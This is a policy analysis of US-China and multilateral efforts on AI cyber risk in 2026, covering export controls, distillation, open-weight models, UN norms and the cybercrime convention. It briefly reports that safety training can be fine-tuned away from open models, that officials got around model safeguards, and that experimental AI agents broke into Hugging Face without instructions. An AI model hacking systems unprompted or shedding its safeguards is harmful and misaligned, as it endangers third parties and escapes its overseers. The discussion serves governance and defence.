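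In April in Singapore, a Chinese think tank asked for access to Anthropic's AI model at a Track II dialogue, a meeting of experts and former officials who have no authority to negotiate. Anthropic refused. Telecom Live's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model* relays a New York Times report that the request alarmed the National Security Council and that American officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved it. The think tank may have wanted the model for defence, but Anthropic had no reliable way to tell.

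China Books Review proposed a compromise in which Anthropic's engineers would run Mythos on the code of a few important Chinese companies, up to a fixed amount of use, in return for Chinese restraint. China would get the repairs without getting the model. But few Chinese companies would agree, because they would have to show their code to Anthropic, whose engineers reportedly help the NSA use Mythos against foreign targets (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026).

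Washington added its own restriction on June 12 by barring foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) describes this as the first export control on specific AI models. Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards. The order made little difference to Chinese institutions, which already had no official access, but it shut out security specialists in allied countries. The European Union lost access that Anthropic had offered it days before. On June 26 the government let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the restrictions. Chatham House argues that shutting out foreign testers and allies weakens the evidence and trust that countries would need in a shared crisis.

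Other countries responded by looking for substitutes. Constantin's *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on* (2026) reports that 360 Security in Beijing and Sakana AI in Tokyo both launched models presented as alternatives. China also considered restricting its own models. Its commerce ministry spent a month discussing limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026). The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) adds that concern about Mythos was one reason. If the United States and China had both closed off their best models, security specialists elsewhere would have had fewer capable models to work with, but each government's hackers could still have used their own country's.

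### Copying by distillation

Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another. A laboratory sends a stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the replies. This is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. Companies often distil their own models, but American companies forbid competitors from distilling them.

On September 8, twelve days before Bessent met He, the FBI, the NSA and America's civilian cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The Associated Press's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that Beijing rejected the charge the next day. Outsiders cannot easily judge who is right, because an ordinary customer's question can look just like a distiller's, and the companies that hold the logs compete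 with those they accuse.

The quarrel had already led to threats of sanctions. InternetUA's *Китай дедалі більше хвилюється щодо ШІ-моделі Mythos перед самітом Трампа і Сі* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Bessent threatened to punish intellectual-property theft by AI developers after Moonshot released a new model in July. China's commerce ministry promised "all necessary measures" in reply. Chinese officials planned no immediate action but were considering sanctioning American AI companies or adding them to a restricted list. They also asked why Anthropic would not let China use Mythos for ordinary purposes.

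Distillation makes it harder for companies to share information about criminals. Companies look for distillers partly by watching for accounts that send many systematic requests, and they may use similar methods to find hackers. Explaining these methods to a Chinese laboratory could teach a suspected distiller how to avoid detection. Measures against distillation can also hinder legitimate work. *Claude Fable 5 curbs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic restricted Fable 5 to keep Chinese laboratories out, but Western researchers complained most and the company soon made concessions.

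Either government can report an escaped agent without first settling any of this, and they still agreed to the incident channel 17 days after the accusation.

### Models that nobody can recall

Most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights. This has won them users around the world, including many who could not afford American models or did not want to depend on them.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can train it to refuse dangerous requests, use separate software to screen what goes in and comes out, and close the accounts of people who misuse it. Someone who downloads the weights gets only the first of these protections, and can remove it. The tendency to refuse is stored in the same parameters as everything else the model has learned, so further training can change it. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith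 and Ladish, 2023) describes removing nearly all the refusals from a large Meta model, for less than $200 and without noticeably harming its other abilities.

Suppose the United States and China agreed that AI models must refuse to write exploits for hospital equipment. Anthropic could apply the rule to Claude and tighten it whenever someone got around it. Moonshot could train Kimi to refuse the same requests and pass the same test as Claude on the day it published the weights. A week later, a criminal could retrain a copy to write the exploits, and Moonshot could not stop them. Hospitals would then be no safer, even though both companies had kept the agreement.

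A standard that worked for open models would have to apply before publication. Laboratories could test each model for hacking ability and withhold the weights of the most capable ones, either permanently or for a few months while defenders fixed vulnerabilities. This would mainly disadvantage China, because its companies rely on publishing models far more than the leading American ones do. Beijing might ask for chips in exchange. Washington would also find it hard to object to open models in general, since its own AI Action Plan encourages American companies to publish them.

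In July, ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* considered what Beijing would do when a Chinese laboratory built a model as capable as Mythos. Beijing might let the company publish the weights, restrict the model at first to ministries and trusted companies, or keep it secret. None of the four writers gave publication more than a 45% chance. One argued that the benefits of openness, such as prestige, were spread thinly, while the harm would fall on security agencies that did not want dissidents to have powerful hacking tools. In November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly matched Mythos 5 in British tests. Officials may have reviewed the model privately first, but from the outside Beijing appeared to have let the company publish.

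Defenders would lose useful tools if China stopped publishing its models. Hugging Face could investigate its own break-in because it had a Chinese model that ran on its own machines and didn't refuse the work. Poorer countries also value these models for their low price and the independence they offer. If a bank in Nairobi had moved its security checks to Fable 5 in the week of its release, it would have lost them on June 12 because of a decision in Washington, whereas a downloaded Chinese model would have kept working. *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI* (Lo, 2026), an opinion column, makes much the same point. American restrictions therefore strengthen demand for the models whose safeguards are easiest to remove.

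Delaying the most capable models by a few months would preserve most of these benefits. The bank in Nairobi could keep using a model that is a few months old, and Hugging Face needed a model that would not refuse to help, even if it was not the most capable one. But a delay helps only if defenders use the time to repair their systems, and poorer countries would need help with repairs too.

### Opposition at home

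American politicians disagree about talks with China even within the same party. When Semafor asked three senators about the talks after the May summit, James Lankford, a Republican, supported them. Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to them but wanted details. Richard Blumenthal, also a Democrat, thought they would probably lead to theft of intellectual property.

Congress is more united on chips. The House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and senators have proposed tracking advanced chips and reviewing licences to sell them to China. These bills could limit what a president can offer Beijing. For example, Congress might be able to block a deal that traded chips for a delay in publishing Chinese models.

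Other Americans suspect that warnings about AI are a cover for regulation. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory testing of frontier models and government power to block risky training. Axios reported in December that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. People who share this view would presumably object to an agreement with China that committed the United States to similar testing. When Trump and Xi agreed on the incident channel in September, Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

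Chinese opposition is harder to see because most of it takes place inside the government. The minister of state security has warned publicly about American models, and some officials do not want foreigners to use the best Chinese models. Others want cheap, capable AI to raise productivity. A ChinaTalk writer points out that the people expert enough to brief the leadership on AI also have a stake in the industry. Chinese officials who distrust the talks can cite American statements. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who is leading the AI talks, told a New York business audience that America must lead in AI and "will write the rules of the next economy" (*Remarks from Secretary of the Treasury Scott Bessent*).

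### Could the race stop a warning?

The race obstructs common limits on models, shared access to them and delays in publishing their weights, because each would help one side to lead. Sharing reports on misuse is also difficult while American companies suspect Chinese laboratories of copying their work. But a notice that an AI agent has escaped would barely help the recipient build a better model. Bessent proposed the notification system days after Trump rejected a slowdown because it would help China catch up. The Associated Press quotes Bessent as wanting "more transparency" between the two leading AI powers.

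Competition could still keep a particular warning from being sent. The model that caused most of the trouble at Hugging Face was an experimental one that OpenAI never planned to release. A laboratory with such a model might not want anyone, least of all a rival country, to know it exists. The laboratory could leave the model's name and abilities out of the warning, but Chinese investigators who could not test the model might then doubt the explanation.

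A laboratory might also fear punishment for disclosing an incident. If one of Moonshot's agents broke into an American company, promptly admitting it could give Washington grounds for a ban or for the sanctions Bessent had threatened. An American laboratory could worry about Beijing's restricted list and about its own government, which had disabled two of Anthropic's models within days of their release.

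The dispute over chips could shut down the channel itself. China suspended a cyber working group in 2014 after the United States charged five Chinese military officers, and it could suspend the AI dialogue after a new export rule. Meetings are easy to cancel in protest, but refusing to answer an emergency message would be more dangerous, since the message might concern an AI agent still inside a Chinese hospital's network.

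## Can agreements among many states do what two rivals cannot?

Even if the American and Chinese governments kept their incident channel working and made their companies hold back the most dangerous models, a gang in a third country could still rent servers in a fourth and download a model made in a fifth. For this reason Zheng Lefeng, in the Brookings collection, considers cooperation between the two countries necessary but "far from sufficient". Zheng hopes it would lead to a wider system for keeping dangerous AI away from non-state actors, and compares this with the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

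### How far does the nuclear comparison hold?

Nearly every country belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which recognises five nuclear powers. The other members promise not to acquire the bomb and let inspectors check their nuclear material. These duties fall on governments, but Zheng argues that the system around the treaty also kept the bomb from terrorists. Uranium and plutonium were hard to obtain, governments had to police their own companies and citizens, and the major powers agreed that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable.

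Governments could police AI companies in a similar way. In 2004 the UN Security Council, with American, Chinese and Russian votes, ordered every country to ban non-state actors from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The council could in principle order every country to make its AI laboratories protect their models from theft and report escaped agents. Rivals can also lead such an effort. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967, while backing opposite sides in the Vietnam War.

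Zheng acknowledges that the comparison fails on materials. Around 2000 the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan ran a smuggling network that sold Libya centrifuge parts and a bomb design. Libya still had no material for a bomb when it gave up its programme in 2003, because enriching uranium takes years of skilled work. Someone who downloads a capable AI model has the finished product and can copy it for almost nothing. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to uranium, since few factories make them and training a frontier model takes thousands of them. But running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so chip controls do little to stop criminals from using it once a company has published the weights.

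Countries that gave up nuclear weapons got benefits in return, including help with nuclear power. Poorer countries would presumably want a similar bargain on AI. At a UN meeting in July 2026, Algeria warned that the digital divide could become a "security divide" if only a few countries had advanced AI for cyber operations, according to the UN transcript *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*. Qi Haotian likewise wants the United States and China to help developing countries strengthen their defences instead of excluding them from the technology.

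The nuclear agreements are themselves in poor shape. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), New START expired in February 2026 without a successor. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference, held every five years, also ended that year without an agreed document.

A treaty on nuclear accidents may be a better precedent for uninstructed AI hacking. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly until a Swedish power station detected the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted a convention requiring countries to promptly notify others of any accident whose radiation could reach them. The Soviet Union, the United States and China all signed it. An AI version would need a definition of an accident and a deadline for reporting one. GCSP suggests a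 list that includes "autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm" and a reporting window of about 72 hours, similar to the one in a New York state law. But a government could hide an AI accident more easily than Chernobyl, because the victims of an escaped agent may never notice it.

### The rule about territory

In 2015 experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace, and the UN General Assembly endorsed them. Under these norms, countries should, among other things, avoid damaging one another's critical infrastructure and respond when a country whose infrastructure is under attack asks for help. They also should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for "internationally wrongful acts" online.

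"Internationally wrongful" is a legal term for a government's breach of its obligations, so a narrow reading of the norm would not cover ordinary criminals. But the 2015 experts also wrote that governments should try to stop non-state actors from using their territory in this way, and Switzerland repeated that reading at the UN in July 2026.

A second group of experts, which again included all three powers, explained in 2021 how the norm should work. The victim's government should notify the country the attack seems to come from. That country should acknowledge the message and take reasonable steps to stop the attack, but need not monitor everything on its networks. The experts added that an attack from a country's territory does not by itself make that country responsible.

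This procedure would suit cases involving an escaped AI agent. In the earlier example, police investigating the attack on the Chengdu hospital could ask Singapore who had rented the servers in Singapore, days before anyone considered contacting the United States. A channel between the United States and China would not help with that request.

The norm's weakness is the word "knowingly". A government can avoid learning about the gangs on its territory, or deny knowing about them, and no court or inspector will check. Russia endorsed the norms but has rarely acted against ransomware gangs that attack foreigners. The REvil arrests were an exception. In July 2026 the European Union and Britain imposed sanctions on Russians they accused of taking part in a network of intelligence officers, companies, activists and criminals that attacks Europe. Britain also blamed Russian intelligence for a failed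 attack on Poland's energy system that could have left up to 500,000 people without electricity in winter. If Britain is right, Russia directly broke the norm on critical infrastructure.

All three powers still endorse the norms, and each accuses at least one of the others of breaking them. The norms give governments an agreed standard to cite when they complain, but any punishment is up to the victim and its allies.

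### A permanent forum

Until 2025 the UN discussed these norms in temporary groups. For a while two groups met at the same time, because the United States had backed one and Russia the other. The Global Mechanism, a permanent forum open to every UN member, took over in 2026. It works by consensus, so any country can block a decision.

The three powers want different things from the UN Global Mechanism. According to NAIIS's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account by a Russian association of information-security experts, Russia called for legally binding agreements at the first full session, held in New York from July 20 to 24. Russia also proposed cyber exercises under UN auspices to help developing countries. Washington has long opposed a new treaty and preferred to apply existing norms. France sided with Washington in July and complained that the countries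 promoting a treaty were the first to violate the UN Charter.

China wants new rules too, including some for AI. Tao and Sun (2026), in *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN*, report that China proposed a global standard for testing the cybersecurity risks of large AI models. This is surprising because Chinese accounts of the bilateral dialogue do not mention testing. Beijing may prefer to discuss testing in a forum where Washington has less influence. China's position paper also defends every country's right to choose its own AI products without taking sides, which would protect the market for Chinese open-weight models.

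Speakers on the first day of the session described AI as a tool that human attackers use. On the second day, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Türkiye came closest to proposing something that would also help with accidents, suggesting that governments share information about "AI-enabled incidents", agree on voluntary safeguards for powerful models and consider who should have access to their most sensitive abilities. Switzerland replied, in effect, that AI needs no new norms because the existing ones apply to any technology. New Zealand wanted the forum to leave AI governance to other UN bodies, according to the United Nations transcript of the second day.

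So far the forum has mostly argued about procedure. Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky* describes a dispute in March over who should run its working groups. Russia, backed by China and Iran, wanted every country to have a veto over the appointments, while European countries and Japan supported the chair's right to make them. The chair went ahead with the appointments. Australia and Egypt now lead the group on threats, according to *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

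Governments have also kept each other's experts out. Estonia objected to the Russian security company Positive Technologies, which it accuses of supporting Russian hacking, while Russia objected to four participants Italy had hoped to hear from. In Global Partners Digital's *Joint Multistakeholder Statement on the Objections to the Participation of Stakeholders* (2026), more than 30 organisations and experts protested about the number of exclusions. These exclusions matter especially for AI because companies and independent researchers discovered most of the known accidents. The working groups are due to meet for the first time from December 7 to 11, 2026, according to Global Partners Digital.

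The most practical thing the forum inherited is a directory of diplomats and technical staff whom other governments can contact about a cyber incident. More than a hundred countries have named contacts since 2024. The Chinese police in the hospital example could use it to find the right office in Singapore. Russia championed the directory and wants to improve it, so it is one of the few parts of the UN's work that Russian and Western governments both support.

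### The cybercrime convention

Unlike the norms, the UN Convention against Cybercrime will bind the countries that ratify it. Russia began the campaign for it. Many Western countries had already joined the Budapest Convention of 2001, which Russia refused to join because it lets foreign police obtain some data without asking the local government. In 2019 the General Assembly voted to negotiate a new treaty, over American objections. It adopted the text without a vote in December 2024, and the United States did not object.

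About seventy countries, including China, Russia and Britain, signed the UN cybercrime convention in Hanoi in October 2025, as did the European Union. The United States did not sign and said it was still reviewing the text. Signatories are not bound until they ratify the convention, which takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification. The UN's convention against corruption took almost two years to collect 30 ratifications, so the cybercrime convention is unlikely to take effect before 2027. In the United States, ratification would require a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

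Members must make it a crime to break into computers, tamper with data or commit fraud online. They must also be able to order a company to preserve electronic evidence for up to 90 days and then hand it over. Each country has to keep a contact point open around the clock so that foreign police can ask for urgent help. If an extortionist used an AI company's agent, police could order the company to save the conversation logs before they were routinely deleted.

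The human rights objections are mainly about how far these powers extend. Countries can request electronic evidence of any "serious crime", which means any offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years, even if the suspect never hacked anything. A government that punishes insults to its president with five years in prison could ask another member for a critic's private messages. The other country may refuse if it believes the real motive is to punish someone's political opinions, but it does not have to, so two authoritarian governments could grant each other's requests.

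Human rights groups and technology companies campaigned against the convention for this reason. They also feared that governments would prosecute security researchers who look for flaws in order to report them. Supporters can point to an article that rules out using the convention to suppress human rights. Iran tried to remove some of the convention's safeguards in the final negotiations and lost the votes. But each country's own courts will apply the safeguards, so they will protect people less in countries with weak courts. This is a practical worry because China and Russia have a broader idea of information security.

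### Do these texts reach AI?

Neither the norms nor the convention was written with AI agents in mind, but both use general terms.

| Case | UN norms | Cybercrime convention |
|---|---|---|
| An extortionist breaks in with an AI agent | The country where the extortionist works should act once it knows | A crime, whatever tool the extortionist used |
| A government's own hackers shut down a hospital | The government should not do this | A crime on paper, but their own government would have to prosecute or extradite them |
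| A company publishes a model that criminals later use | No clear duty to prevent it | No crime unless the company intended criminal use |
| An AI agent breaks in without instructions | The agent's home country should act once it knows | No crime without intent, though police may still investigate |

The convention does ban distributing hacking software, but only if the software is mainly for committing crimes and the distributor intends it for that use. A general-purpose model like Kimi K3.1 Pro does not fit that description. Artex would be a harder case, but its developer could cite an exception for authorized security testing tools.

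The convention could still help investigators explain hacking that nobody told an AI system to do. Police can open a criminal investigation before they know whether anyone intended the intrusion, and they can ask another member state to preserve the AI laboratory's logs. But the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, would not have to answer such requests unless it joined.

### Bodies that include all the rivals

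In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI itself: a scientific panel of 40 experts, who will publish yearly reports on the evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss it. Zheng wants both to address misuse by non-state actors. Their remit excludes military AI, so governments would probably keep most of their own hacking off the agenda.

China has embraced this work. Its vice minister of science and technology promoted the country's part in UN-led rules for AI at a meeting in May 2026, according to the American security publication War on the Rocks, which sees China's involvement as a bid to set the world's standards. The United States rejects the idea of global governance of AI. In February it was one of two countries that voted against the panel's proposed members, while 117 voted in favour. The panel can still study American models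 and has two American scientists as members, but Washington is unlikely to act on its advice. The Global Dialogue ends with a non-binding summary by its chairs.

APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific economies, includes the United States, China and Russia, and the Americans take it more seriously. Its ministers adopted a statement on AI in Chengdu in July 2026. In November the Chinese official chairing preparations for the Shenzhen summit announced an "important consensus" on AI but gave no details (Stan, 2026, *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China’s Chen Xu says*). The forum has been more useful for bringing leaders together. The three presidents were due to meet as a group for the first time at the summit, according to an article Zhang wrote beforehand (2026, *What Xi, Trump, and Putin Should Agree on in Shenzhen*).

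China is also building its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Tao and Sun report that 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai in July. If the United States doesn't join, poorer countries may have to choose between Chinese and American advice on AI security, or try to follow both.

### Groups without China and Russia

The White House started the Counter Ransomware Initiative in 2021 for countries to work together against ransomware. It now has about seventy members, but neither China nor Russia belongs. In 2023 many member governments promised not to pay ransoms from public funds. When the members met in Singapore in October 2025, they issued guidance on protecting companies from attacks through their suppliers.

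It is hard to tell how much the initiative has reduced ransomware. Singapore told the UN in July that researchers had counted nearly 8,000 cases worldwide in 2025 on the websites where gangs name their victims. The count leaves out victims who paid quickly. Britain, a leading member, said the threat had proved resilient despite years of international action. Attacks might have been even more common without the initiative, but it has not solved the problem.

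Police in like-minded countries can move quickly. In July 2025, forces from a dozen countries took more than a hundred servers offline to stop NoName057(16), a Russian group that floods European websites with traffic. They arrested one person in France and one in Spain, and Germany issued warrants for six suspects in Russia. Within days the group was attacking websites again. Its most important members were in Russia, which would not arrest them.

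Small groups of states can also help countries with few specialists. In June 2025 a ransomware attack on Tonga's health system locked the whole population's medical records, and hospitals went back to pen and paper. Foreign partners helped restore the system. In 2026 Tonga, Australia and New Zealand jointly blamed an affiliate of a known ransomware gang. They could do this without Russia or China agreeing to the wording, though it did not lead to anyone being imprisoned.

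A network of government institutes that test AI has similar strengths and limits. The United States, Britain, Japan and seven others founded it in 2024, without China. In 2025 members worked together on how to test AI agents for hacking and fraud. The American and British institutes needed no permission from Beijing to test Kimi K3, because its weights were public. But they could not test it until Moonshot released it, and they could not make the company delay the release while defenders prepared. China is now proposing a world standard for such tests at the UN, but the governments that have published the most about running them meet without China.

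### How many countries are enough?

Brazil told the UN that talks on ransomware and AI among like-minded countries were "echo chambers" that lose effectiveness and legitimacy by leaving others out. It wants to move these talks into the Global Mechanism. This would give every country a say, but it would also give Russia a veto over advice on how to fight ransomware. The like-minded countries could instead publish their advice for everyone and keep the decisions to themselves. Poorer countries would still get most of the benefit.

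The number of countries an agreement needs depends on its purpose. Two countries could greatly improve the safeguards on the best models, though Zheng's worry about other suppliers will become more serious as more countries learn to build such models. Arresting criminals requires cooperation from the countries where they live, and seventy willing governments cannot make up for Russia's refusal. Tracing an intrusion may require help from any country with servers to rent, so a voluntary directory with more than a hundred members could be more useful than a strict treaty with ten.
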